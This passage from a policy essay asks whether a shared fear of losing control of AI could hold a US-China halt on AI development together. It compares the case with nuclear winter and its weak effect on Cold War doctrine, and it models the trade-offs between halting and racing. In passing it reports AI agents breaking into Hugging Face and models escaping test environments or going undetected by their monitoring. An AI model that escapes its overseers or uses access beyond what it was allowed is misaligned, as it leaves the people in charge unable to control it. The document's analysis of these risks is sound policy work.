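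Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of restraint. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, would always decide whether to use them. The survey's respondents feared an accident from AI in this field more than any other outcome, including an enemy's action. McGuire calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he can't think of another military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

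Other work addresses loss of control directly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that an expert from RAND told lawmakers in March 2025 to think through how they would respond if AGI became an independent actor. Later that year, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, urged security experts to take the danger seriously, listing it alongside cyberattacks and biological threats (CNAS, 2025). A CNAS (2026) report examines how misalignment could arise in military and intelligence work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights and stronger safety cultures.

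Governments have practiced for AI crises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated emergency. RAND had run 52 AGI exercises using nine scenarios by the time Girven described the program.

This evidence makes it hard to claim that security institutions ignore loss of control. But much of it comes from think tanks, whose advice governments may not follow, and most of the exercises cover what to do after something has gone wrong. A military that insists on reliable weapons may delay using an AI system without wanting to stop its development. Neither a response plan nor a reliability standard shows that a government would give up a lead in AI to avoid loss of control.

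### When a low weight is defensible

An agency can reasonably concentrate on foreign rivals if another part of the government is responsible for loss-of-control risk and can influence the decision. That condition does not seem to hold in the United States. The survey found agreement that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. If no other part of the government assesses the risk, the government's overall view will reflect the agency's narrow focus.

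McGuire makes the strongest case for dealing with the rival first. He estimates that China is eight months behind in AI and says its government cares more about catching up than about shared dangers. To the only official dialogue on AI safety, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then negotiate seriously, because an agreement would limit a stronger opponent, and would comply for fear of detection and reprisal.

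This argument is about how to reach an agreement, so it gives no reason to break one that China is already keeping. It also depends on which shared danger matters most. McGuire's example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, and a larger American lead would not necessarily make that more likely. If the main danger is loss of control, the United States could increase that danger by building more powerful models to extend its lead, but not by slowing China with export controls. Rendall and his co-authors add that China doesn't yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the United States acted as though China already were.

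A state whose rival is racing can also reasonably give the total risk less weight, because joining the race may add little to it. But if an agency keeps using that lower weight after the rival has stopped, it will make defection look better than it is.

Rendall and his co-authors suggest that governments that dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival's AI program to keep it from being built. Convincing officials that AI could be decisive could therefore make the world more dangerous if they aren't also convinced that a halt would work.

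The worse officials expect loss of control to be, the more they can discount it and still have reason to keep a halt. If the risk of losing control is 10% and winning is worth 1, an official who puts the loss at 10 has to give it at least 90% of its full weight to favor the halt. At a loss of 20, 45% is enough, and at 100, only 9%. Officials who expect extinction can therefore discount the danger heavily and still have reason to comply, while those who expect a severe but survivable disaster can discount it very little.

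## Nuclear winter and its effect on nuclear doctrine

Nuclear winter is probably the closest historical parallel to losing control of AI. In 1983, scientists warned that soot from burning cities could chill much of the planet, so a country that launched a large nuclear attack might starve even if nobody fired back. There is little evidence that this warning changed what the nuclear powers built or planned, as it should have if a shared danger is enough to make states hold back. However, they already had strong reasons not to start a nuclear war.

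### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometers away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines, rupturing fuel tanks and short-circuiting wiring. In a city with plenty to burn and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that pulls in air from all sides and drives a column of hot smoke upward.

The harm depends heavily on how high the smoke rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove smoke within days or weeks. Soot can stay for years in the stratosphere above, where there is no rain and the air mixes slowly, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress ordered. Soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and can lift the soot higher.

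With less sunlight reaching the ground, land cools quickly, and the oceans more slowly. Rainfall patterns change within about two weeks. The smoke and gases also damage the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light reaches surviving plants and people.

Farming can't tolerate much cooling. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that the 1815 eruption of Tambora cooled the world by only about 1°C, yet Europe and America remember 1816 as "the year without a summer". He wrote that a drop of 12 to 15°C would eliminate wheat and corn production in the United States. Countries far from the war could starve too, because many depend on imported grain.

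### The TTAPS study

For decades, research on the effects of nuclear weapons overlooked smoke. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to it in 1982, after a journal asked Crutzen for an article about ozone, but they did not estimate how far the smoke would lower temperatures. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, published an estimate in Science in December 1983. Their paper became known as TTAPS, after their initials, and Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter".

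They calculated the effects of several dozen imaginary wars, including these four:

| War | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities or industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Largest | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

(A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT, about 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.)

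In the baseline war, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), a review by Scouras, Ice and Proper from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Temperatures stayed below normal until the calculation ended at 300 days, and the cold would have lasted longer. Daylight fell to a few percent of its normal level in the baseline war and to about 0.1% in the largest war, which is too dark for plants to grow.

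The most surprising result came from the scenario of a war against cities. It used less than 1% of the explosive power in the superpowers' arsenals but still caused a severe winter, because it set fire to the centers of 100 cities and the cooling depended more on what burned than on the size of the bombs.

The model was crude because it simulated only vertical changes in the atmosphere, so it could not show winds spreading the smoke or oceans warming the land. Sagan estimated that a fuller model might reduce the cooling by about 30%, for instance from 40°C to 30°C, which would still be catastrophic.

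The smoke estimates were also uncertain. A study for the Pentagon examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities and found that wildfires would produce less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. But the study did not settle how much smoke cities would produce, and Sagan considered city fires the most sensitive trigger for nuclear winter.

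### Sagan's argument about a first strike

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. In 1983, the United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each side also had dozens of bases, ports and command posts. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, so Sagan calculated that a convincing first strike would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads.

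Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Any first strike large enough to work would therefore ruin the country that launched it, "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". This is the strong reply, with nuclear winter in place of loss of control. Sagan also saw that leaders must believe in the danger (premise 3), and he expected the publicity around the research to convince them.

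His argument applies more to the attacker than to the victim. If the first strike has already filled the stratosphere with soot, retaliation makes the cold only somewhat worse, so fear of winter gives the victim little reason to hold back. The added-risk condition has the same effect in an AI race. But if the first strike burns little, retaliation against cities might cause the winter, and the victim would have reason to hesitate.

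Sagan considered several ways a state might try to escape the danger. It could keep its attack just below the threshold for nuclear winter and hope the victim would be afraid to cross it. He thought this reckless, because the victim's response would be unpredictable and such a small attack would leave most of the victim's forces intact. A state could also develop small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding. Several thousand of these might go off without causing a nuclear winter, so he considered them the perfect first-strike weapon once states knew of the TTAPS findings.

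He preferred cutting the world's arsenals by more than 90%, to below the threshold. About a thousand warheads had seemed a sufficient deterrent in the 1950s and 1960s, so he thought the superpowers could remove the danger and still deter each other.

The threshold was the weakest part of the argument. The General Accounting Office, which investigates the government for Congress, interviewed scientists for its audit *Nuclear Winter* (1986), and most of them doubted that anyone could state the threshold so simply. The amount of smoke depends on what burns and the weather, as well as on the number of warheads.

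### Weinberger's report to Congress

Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess the new research and its consequences for policy. In the department's response, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger accepted that the scientists probably had the basic mechanism right, but said nobody could predict the size of the effect. He quoted an advisory panel that could not rule out either a war with no lasting effect on the climate or one followed by months of freezing temperatures.

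He rejected the idea that the prospect of nuclear winter would be enough to restrain Moscow. He argued that the United States could not be confident that Soviet leaders expected such effects from every attack the United States needed to deter, so it would not lower its standards for deterrence. He added that American strategy did not target populations, which would limit the smoke. GAO later pointed out that this did not establish how many military or industrial targets were in or near cities.

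Weinberger argued that modernization was already making a nuclear winter less likely. More accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads, and over about 20 years the total yield of the American stockpile had fallen by a factor of nearly four. Better communications would also reduce the pressure to fire early in a crisis.

Weinberger pointed to an American proposal to limit each side to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, a cut of about a third. The two sides would still have had 10,000 between them, five times the top of the danger range Sagan had estimated. Weinberger conceded that any cuts achievable soon would do little to limit the consequences of a large nuclear war.

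Weinberger had higher hopes for missile defense. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan had begun the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on shooting down missiles in flight. Weinberger wrote that even a single layer of defenses might do more to protect the climate than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon. Sagan had already challenged this, noting that even optimists expected 5% to 30% of attacking missiles to get through. If each side fired everything it had, 5% of the roughly 18,000 strategic warheads would be 900, which is within the range he considered dangerous.

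Civil defense stayed as it was. The Federal Emergency Management Agency thought it impractical to change its plans until the science was clearer.

Weinberger concluded that nuclear winter supported every major policy the administration already had, though he acknowledged that these policies predated the research. In his preface, he recalled earlier scares about the global effects of nuclear war and wrote that officials had decided each time that the basic policy was sound even if the effect was severe. If so, better climate science would probably not have changed their view of the policy.

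He did allow for some later changes, such as new targeting options, but said the department did not yet know enough to choose them. Exploding weapons closer to the ground, for example, might start fewer fires but would increase radioactive fallout.

### Inside the US government

GAO auditors looked for changes in practice and found almost none. A Joint Chiefs of Staff official told them that nobody had issued or planned any new policy guidance because of nuclear winter. When planners estimated the damage from a nuclear strike, they counted only the immediate effects of the blast and left out fires and climate effects.

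Two preliminary studies for the Pentagon had explored what nuclear winter would mean for policy, but the department did not treat either as a basis for action. The White House science office wanted to settle the basic science first, and one of its officials thought policy assessments were four to six years away. The office complained that GAO gave the theory too much credit by discussing policy. The government raised research spending from $3.5 million in 1985 to $5.5 million in 1986, short of the $14 million proposed in that year's most ambitious plan. Congress was dissatisfied with Weinberger's report and demanded another.

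Ignorance does not explain this inaction, since some officials evidently took the danger seriously, at least in writing. The Pentagon's nuclear effects agency warned of "atmospheric trauma" from fires and smoke in a February 1984 briefing, since published by the National Security Archive at George Washington University. In 1988, an interagency study projected that nuclear war would severely disrupt food production, processing and distribution. Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

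### Soviet statements and planning

Soviet officials publicly accepted nuclear winter at once and scolded Western skeptics. Sagan thanked Soviet scientists for independently confirming the danger. Weinberger disputed this, saying the scientists had put worst-case American estimates into an obsolete American climate model and had repeatedly ignored requests for data from old Soviet nuclear tests and large fires.

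Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, note that the Soviet Union publicly used nuclear winter theory to argue against NATO's plans for limited nuclear war and its deployment of new missiles in Europe. They found no record that Soviet leaders changed, or even questioned, their own weapons or strategy because of the theory. In 1984, the political scientist Leon Goure told Congress that he saw no public sign that it had influenced Soviet doctrine or civil defense.

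These judgments come from American analysts, several of whom worked for the Pentagon and none of whom could observe Soviet war planning directly. The Soviet government could have exploited the theory for propaganda and still believed it, but any such belief had no visible effect on Soviet forces in the years when the theory got the most attention.

### Whether nuclear winter helped end the arms race

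The best evidence for an effect comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who said in 2000 that warnings of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". Some of the scientists have also claimed that their work helped persuade both governments to reduce their arsenals. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide did fall, from about 70,000 at the peak to roughly 13,000 when Scouras et al. wrote in 2023.

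However, Scouras and colleagues conclude that nuclear winter has had "very little—if any—impact" on American strategy, and they found little evidence from the 1980s to support Gorbachev's recollection. They attribute the smaller yields and arsenals to better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War. GAO likewise saw little sign that nuclear winter had helped bring the two sides back to arms talks.

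The pattern of the cuts also fits their conclusion. A government cutting its arsenal for fear of a nuclear winter would presumably have removed cities from its target lists or aimed for a total below Sagan's threshold. The Johns Hopkins team found no nuclear state that had changed its war plans to account for a winter, and 13,000 warheads is still more than six times the top of Sagan's range. Gorbachev may have meant only that the theory encouraged him to end an arms race he already wanted to end, not that he based any particular decision on it.

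Fear of nuclear winter may also have restrained leaders without leaving a written record. But nobody can tell how much it helped prevent nuclear war, since there had been none in the decades before 1983 either.

Nuclear winter's clearest political effect may have been on countries without nuclear weapons. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that the prospect of worldwide climatic harm was an important reason for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations adopted in 2017. Yet essentially all the nuclear states are modernizing or expanding their arsenals. The danger persuaded countries that could only suffer from a nuclear war, but they could not disarm the nuclear states. Countries with no frontier AI of their own may end up in the same position.

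### The science since the Cold War

Research nearly stopped in the mid-1990s, although enough weapons remained to cause a winter if the scientists were right. It resumed in 2007 with studies of a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 weapons of about the size used at Hiroshima. Alan Robock, Toon and others calculated that this war would cool the world by an average of 1.25°C and reduce rain and snow by 10% for years. They calculated that a much larger war between the United States and Russia would cool the world by 7 to 8°C and reduce rain and snow by 45%.

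In 2018, a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same war between India and Pakistan, with the same climate model, as an earlier study that had found cooling of up to 1.6°C. None of the group's simulations produced a nuclear winter. The two groups differed mainly over how much material would burn and whether a firestorm would carry the smoke into the stratosphere. Robock and his colleagues replied that the fire Los Alamos simulated was not typical of a densely populated city. In 2020, a third group, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the earlier study had.

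Ross argues that the dispute has divided scientists by institution since the 1980s. University scientists and civilian agencies tend to find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which have an interest in nuclear weapons, stress the uncertainties. The argument has some merit, but the intermediate result from Livermore, a weapons laboratory, suggests that a scientist's employer doesn't determine what they find.

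In their June 2025 assessment, the National Academies proposed four wars for future studies to model, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. They noted that many earlier studies had assumed arsenals far larger than today's. They did no modeling of their own, did not estimate the four wars' effects on the climate, and left out radioactive fallout. They concluded that the greatest uncertainties are how cities would burn and how people would respond. They recommended that research groups run their models on the same inputs, which would show why the results differ.

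Scientists largely agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. A United Nations panel is studying the effects of nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale, in the UN's first such study since 1988. Ross wrote in October 2025 that the panel was due to report in 2027.

### Comparison with AI

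The Johns Hopkins team observes that any major nuclear power could cause a nuclear winter, but none could rule one out by itself. Loss of control over frontier AI poses the same problem if one uncontrolled system is enough for a catastrophe. But the two risks also differ in several ways that affect how much we can learn about an AI halt from the nuclear record.

| | Nuclear winter | Loss of control of AI | Effect on the reply |
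|---|---|---|---|
| Other deterrents | Retaliation | None established | Helps and hurts |
| Cause | Using the weapons | Possibly building them | Mostly helps |
| Safe level | A small arsenal still deters | The most valuable abilities may be unsafe | Mostly hurts |
| Evidence | No test is possible | Small failures are visible | Helps and hurts |
| Expert dispute | Gave officials a reason to wait | Could do the same | Hurts before a halt, may help during one |

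#### Other deterrents

By 1983, retaliation alone already made a first strike suicidal. Suppose a leader values a successful strike at 1 and national ruin at −100. By the break-even rule, striking makes sense only if the chance of ruin is below about 1%. With enemy submarines at sea and bombers in the air, the chance was surely far higher. If it was 60%, the expected value of striking was 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 100 = −59.6. If a strike that drew no retaliation still had a 50% chance of causing a ruinous winter, the expected value fell to −79.8. A rational leader would not strike in either case, so an official could accept everything in TTAPS and still see no reason to change the plans.

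This supports the reply. The threat of retaliation already deterred nuclear first strikes, so nuclear winter's failure to change doctrine is weak evidence that states ignore shared dangers. A state considering breaking an AI halt faces no equivalent deterrent, so the risk of losing control could do more to change its decision.

But in an AI halt, the fear of losing control would have to deter defection as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack, and it is less dependable. Each superpower could count many of the other's missiles, whereas governments disagree about whether advanced AI would escape control at all. If the fear faded, only the agreement's inspections and penalties would remain to deter defection. A government today would probably be as unwilling to give up inspections in the hope that its rival feared its own AI as Weinberger was to weaken American deterrence in the hope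 that Moscow feared nuclear winter.

#### Use and possession

A country can keep thousands of warheads for decades, deterring its enemies, without cooling the planet. Fear of a nuclear winter was therefore a reason not to fire warheads but only a weak reason not to build them, so the arms race could continue. With AI, the danger may begin during training, which a halt forbids, so the shared risk is a stronger reason to comply with a halt than it was to stop building nuclear weapons. The difference is smaller for a hacking model, which a state can hold in reserve much as it holds a missile.

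The reply is weaker on the odds of disaster. If TTAPS was right, a large first strike would almost always have caused a nuclear winter, but even many people who are very worried about AI think a defector would probably keep control. Leaders who would never choose certain ruin may still accept a 10% chance of it for a large enough prize.

#### A safe level

Sagan's proposal to shrink nuclear arsenals would have let the superpowers remove the danger of nuclear winter with little loss of security, since a few hundred warheads can destroy a country's main cities regardless of the size of that country's own arsenal. An AI halt would require a greater sacrifice, because a state wants AI to give it a lead over its rival. The nuclear powers have not made even the smaller sacrifice Sagan proposed, partly because all of them would have to cooperate and partly because some officials feared that smaller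 arsenals would encourage conventional war.

In one respect, though, governments may find an AI halt easier to accept, because they would not have to give up a capability they already have. Sagan wanted them to dismantle more than nine-tenths of their nuclear weapons. Under a halt that begins when a trigger capability appears, states could keep the AI they already use and would only have to refrain from building anything stronger.

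A danger line can also make states more willing to approach it. Scouras and colleagues suggest that if both sides feared nuclear winter, they might expect a small nuclear war to stay small and so be less reluctant to start one. In an AI halt, two governments that trusted each other to stop short of disaster might likewise tolerate small violations.

The danger threshold may also shift as technology improves. Burrowing warheads would have let a state attack with less risk of a nuclear winter, just as progress in AI safety could make defection less risky during a halt. In both cases, the shared danger encourages states to look for a safer way to do what they already wanted, which weakens the reply.

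#### Evidence

As Sagan noted, nobody can test the long-term consequences of nuclear war, at least "not more than once". Scientists have to rely on models and on partial comparisons with events such as volcanic eruptions and forest fires. By contrast, AI developers can observe failures of control while they are still small, as several did in 2026. This strengthens the reply, because officials respond more readily to an incident with a victim than to a computer simulation.

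Visible failures can also be reassuring, since people have recovered from every one so far. Nuclear tests were misleading in a similar way, because the superpowers exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before 1963 with no detectable effect on the climate. Sagan explained that the tests were spread over many years and took place in deserts, on coral atolls and on tundra, where there was nothing to set on fire. A long run of harmless AI models could be equally poor evidence about the first one able to overpower its owner. Nobody can safely test that case, so it is as hard to settle by experiment as nuclear winter was.

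#### Room for doubt

The Pentagon cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to keep its policies unchanged. But the panel Weinberger quoted had found a severe winter no easier to rule out than a mild one, which does not mean that a severe winter was unlikely. Officials who want to keep developing AI can use the same argument, because experts disagree about loss of control at least as widely. Anyone trying to negotiate a halt can expect to hear that the science must be settled first.

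Some of the most alarming statements about AI come from people who build it, whereas the weapons laboratories were among the leading skeptics about nuclear winter. Officials could also dismiss Sagan as an outsider who already opposed the arms race. Warnings from AI developers should be harder to dismiss, although David Sacks and others have dismissed them by questioning the companies' motives.

Doubt could help preserve a halt once it is in force. In 1985, waiting for better science meant keeping a large arsenal, because that was the existing policy. During a halt, waiting would mean continued restraint, and officials who wanted to defect would have to argue for a change while experts were still divided. This advantage may not last. Governments lost interest in nuclear winter within about ten years, when the Cold War ended and nuclear war seemed less likely, even though the scientific question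 was still open. If a halt made an AI catastrophe seem equally unlikely, leaders might stop worrying about it too.

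## When only one side fears loss of control

One government's fear of losing control may keep it from defecting, but that fear alone can't sustain a halt. In the earlier worked example, a moderately fearful state keeps the halt only if it expects its rival to do the same. Without strong penalties, it can expect that only if it thinks the rival is afraid too. Each side therefore has to judge what the other believes, and may have reasons to mislead the other.

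### Neither side, one side or both

In their study of nuclear winter and strategy, Scouras and colleagues separate three cases. They think war becomes more likely, though perhaps only slightly, if neither side fears nuclear winter. If both sides fear it and each knows the other does, the risk of all-out war probably falls. If only one side fears it, that side may be at a disadvantage.

The disadvantage arises because deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate. A leader who thinks retaliation would starve the world may hesitate to carry out the threat, and an enemy who knows this has less to fear from attacking. The enemy may also take bigger risks in a crisis, expecting the frightened side to back down. So each side would prefer that only the other feared nuclear winter. Scouras and his co-authors suspect this is a "largely unspoken" reason American strategy ignores nuclear winter. They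 call the size of the disadvantage highly uncertain, but expect it to grow with the gap between the two sides' fears.

The same cases apply to an AI halt. In the worked example, two states that each put L, the loss from losing control, at 5 both race. Two states that put it at 20 both halt, whatever they think of each other. Beliefs about the other side matter most between these values. A state with an L of 12 halts only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will halt. Suppose two such states each think there is a 40% chance that the other is afraid, and that an unafraid rival would race. Both then race, with an expected loss of 1.8 each, although both would have kept the halt if each had known what the other believed.

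Even a state that knows its rival fears loss of control may not halt, because the rival may not trust it to do so. If a state is 70% sure that its rival is afraid, but thinks a frightened rival would trust it only 60% of the time, it sees a 42% chance that the rival will halt, and so it races.

If one state puts L at 20 and the other at 5, with the example's other numbers unchanged, the payoffs are as follows, with the worried state's first:

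| | Unworried state halts | Unworried state races |
|---|---|---|
| Worried state halts | 0, 0 | −2.9, 0.4 |
| Worried state races | −1.1, −1.4 | −3.0, −0.75 |

The worried state does better by halting, whatever its rival does, and the unworried state does better by racing. The worried state therefore halts alone and can expect to lose 2.9. Of this, 0.9 comes from the chance of defeat and 2 from the chance that its rival loses control, the disaster it halted to avoid. This resembles the outcome Roussel and his co-authors call Subversion, but here the states differ in their fears rather than their capabilities.

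### How a rival can exploit fear

The unworried state might keep the halt if it expected a response to cheating. If the worried state detected the cheating early enough to race on equal terms, and did race, the cheater could expect −0.75 instead of 0.4, which is worse than keeping the halt. The unworried state would therefore comply if it thought the chance of such a response was above about 35%.

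But a state with an L of 20 expects to lose 3.0 by joining the race and 2.9 by staying out, so it would stay out, and a rival that knows how frightened it is can ignore its threat to join. A state with an L of 15 would join, because it expects to lose 2.25 by racing and 2.4 by staying out. A moderately frightened state can therefore deter a rival that a very frightened one can't, which gives the very frightened state a reason to hide its fear.

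A worried state has safer ways to punish a cheater, such as trade sanctions. Scouras and his co-authors concluded that cyber, chemical or biological retaliation couldn't replace nuclear retaliation. Substitutes look more promising for AI, at least when the gain from cheating is small. In this example the gain is only 0.4, so inspections backed by a modest penalty would be enough.

Fear also weakens a state's position in negotiations. The worried state would give up anything worth less than 2.9 to get its rival to halt, and the rival would accept anything worth more than 0.4. A rival that knows both numbers can hold out for most of the difference. If it asks for advanced chips, those chips will make it better able to break the agreement later.

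A reputation for fear is useful, however, against a rival that is also fairly frightened. A rival with an L of 12 wants to halt if it can be sure the other side will, and evidence that the other side is terrified gives it that assurance. If a government hides its fear to keep its threats believable, such a rival may conclude that the government is about to cheat.

### Why warnings arouse suspicion

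A state with an L of 5 that is racing an equal rival can expect a payoff of −0.75. If it could frighten the rival into stopping, it could expect 0.4. A state with little fear of its own therefore gains 1.15 from a successful warning, and it loses almost nothing by issuing one. Because worried and unworried states would both give the warning, the rival can't learn much from it.

Scouras and his co-authors think Soviet officials did something like this with nuclear winter. Accepting the theory in public let them cast doubt on whether the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend its allies. Scouras and his co-authors also quote an assessment that Soviet research did little more than "project an image of concern".

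A government's denial that it fears loss of control is no more informative than a claim that it does. A government may take the danger seriously in private but dismiss it in public because it worries about seeming weak or conceding too much to get an agreement.

### Costly signals

A signal of fear is more convincing if an unworried state would lose a lot by sending it. Stopping work while the rival continues is such a signal. In the example, a state with an L of 5 would lose about 0.65 by stopping, while a state with an L of 20 would end up slightly better off. A long stop would therefore be good evidence of fear. A short one, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, is weaker evidence because a bluffer might accept a small loss in the hope that others would stop for longer.

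But a full stop also shows an unworried rival that it can race unopposed. A state that doesn't know how worried its rival is could slow down in stages and make each stage depend on the rival's response. This would be less risky, though each stage would also prove less than a full stop.

Sharing test results could help too, but a state that wanted to scare its rival could pick out the most alarming ones. The results would be more convincing if the rival chose the tests or ran them itself, which would require giving it some access to the model.

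A state that reports an AI incident exposes its own failures, and rivals can use the report against it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, then published a commentary on who should take the blame for AI getting out of control. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026) retells OpenAI's account and uses the incident as proof that American policy gives too little attention to safety. A government that expects such a response will be reluctant to report its own accidents, so a report it makes anyway is more believable. OpenAI's disclosure showed that control had failed, but because it came from a company, it did not show that the American government was afraid.

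A signal that hurts the sender can be much stronger evidence of fear than one that does not. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing fears losing control. If Beijing would call for human control of AI 90% of the time when afraid and 70% of the time when not, such a call raises the official's estimate only to about 36%. If Beijing instead reports a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory, which it would do 40% of the time when afraid and 5% of the time when not, the estimate rises to about 77%. If Beijing would keep the halt when afraid, 77% is well above the 50% that a state with an L of 12 requires.

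Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an agreement that doesn't require either government to know what the other is thinking. They would decide in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which work would slow or stop when those signs appeared. Inspections and penalties would make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, even for a government with little fear of losing control of AI. But a government would have to be somewhat concerned about that danger to accept the inspections.

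### Evidence that helps the other side

The details that make a warning convincing may also be useful to a rival. A full account of how a model escaped from a test environment could help the rival's engineers secure their own test environments, or teach them how to build a better hacking model. Test results also show how far ahead a state is, and that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

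Evidence that an AI system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful, so it can raise the value a rival places on winning. Suppose a rival values winning at 1, puts the loss from losing control, L, at 12, and thinks a lone defector would have only a 5% chance of losing control. It expects to gain 0.35 by defecting. If new evidence raises its estimate of that chance to 10%, it expects to lose 0.3 instead. But if the same evidence also leads the rival to value winning at 1.5, it expects to gain 0.15 and still defects.

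McGuire thinks China treats safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. He wants any dialogue to cover only safety, not export controls, and compares helping China develop advanced AI to helping the Soviet Union with its nuclear weapons. His concern is a good reason to withhold chips and training methods but a weaker reason to withhold news of failures, because a government can report that its monitoring missed an escaped agent for three days without explaining how the agent got out.

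Some sharing is meant to help the other side. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford collection of short essays, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society suggests that Washington consider helping China use AI to protect critical infrastructure. That might make China less afraid of American hacking models and so less desperate to have its own. It could also give Chinese engineers a close look at what American models can do.

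### From Beijing to Washington

U.S.-China dealings in 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a government fears loss of control or is bargaining. When Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the two agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They signed nothing on AI guardrails (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

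Anthropic's Mythos model had given the subject new urgency. Lizzi Lee, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, writes that Chinese officials at first suspected the model was American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They later began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Officials evidently came to take the model's capabilities seriously, but the fear Lee describes is more of an American weapon than of uncontrollable AI. That fear raises D, the loss from a rival's victory, which gives China more reason to race if it thinks the United States is racing. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead.

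Before the next summit, Chinese state media and commentators also questioned Washington's motives, saying it wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

On the morning of his September meeting with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, with Trump beside him, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, takes this as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy differs from its public posture. Trump's dismissals may therefore understate how seriously his government takes the risk of losing control of AI, though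 Bessent could have wanted the notifications only to keep a cyberattack from escalating.

Both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would owe the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) These details matter because if governments had to report a laboratory's failure to control its own model, each report would be a costly signal, whereas a duty to report only attacks that had already reached the other country would reveal very little.

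### Shenzhen

The two leaders met again on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump left China without taking formal questions (Ordoñez, *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*, 2026). At the White House the next day, he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

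The two remarks are compatible, since a president can reject worldwide rules and still want a deal with one rival. But Trump said little about what the guardrails would be. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and doesn't add much, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). If so, they went beyond nuclear weapons, the only case in which McGuire had expected such restraint. But the promise would be hard to check, and it concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop either country from training a stronger model.

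Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. On Monday of that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. An American official could see this as a sensible precaution during negotiations, but a Chinese official could as easily see it as evidence that the United States talks about shared danger while trying to win.

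### The *Qiushi* article

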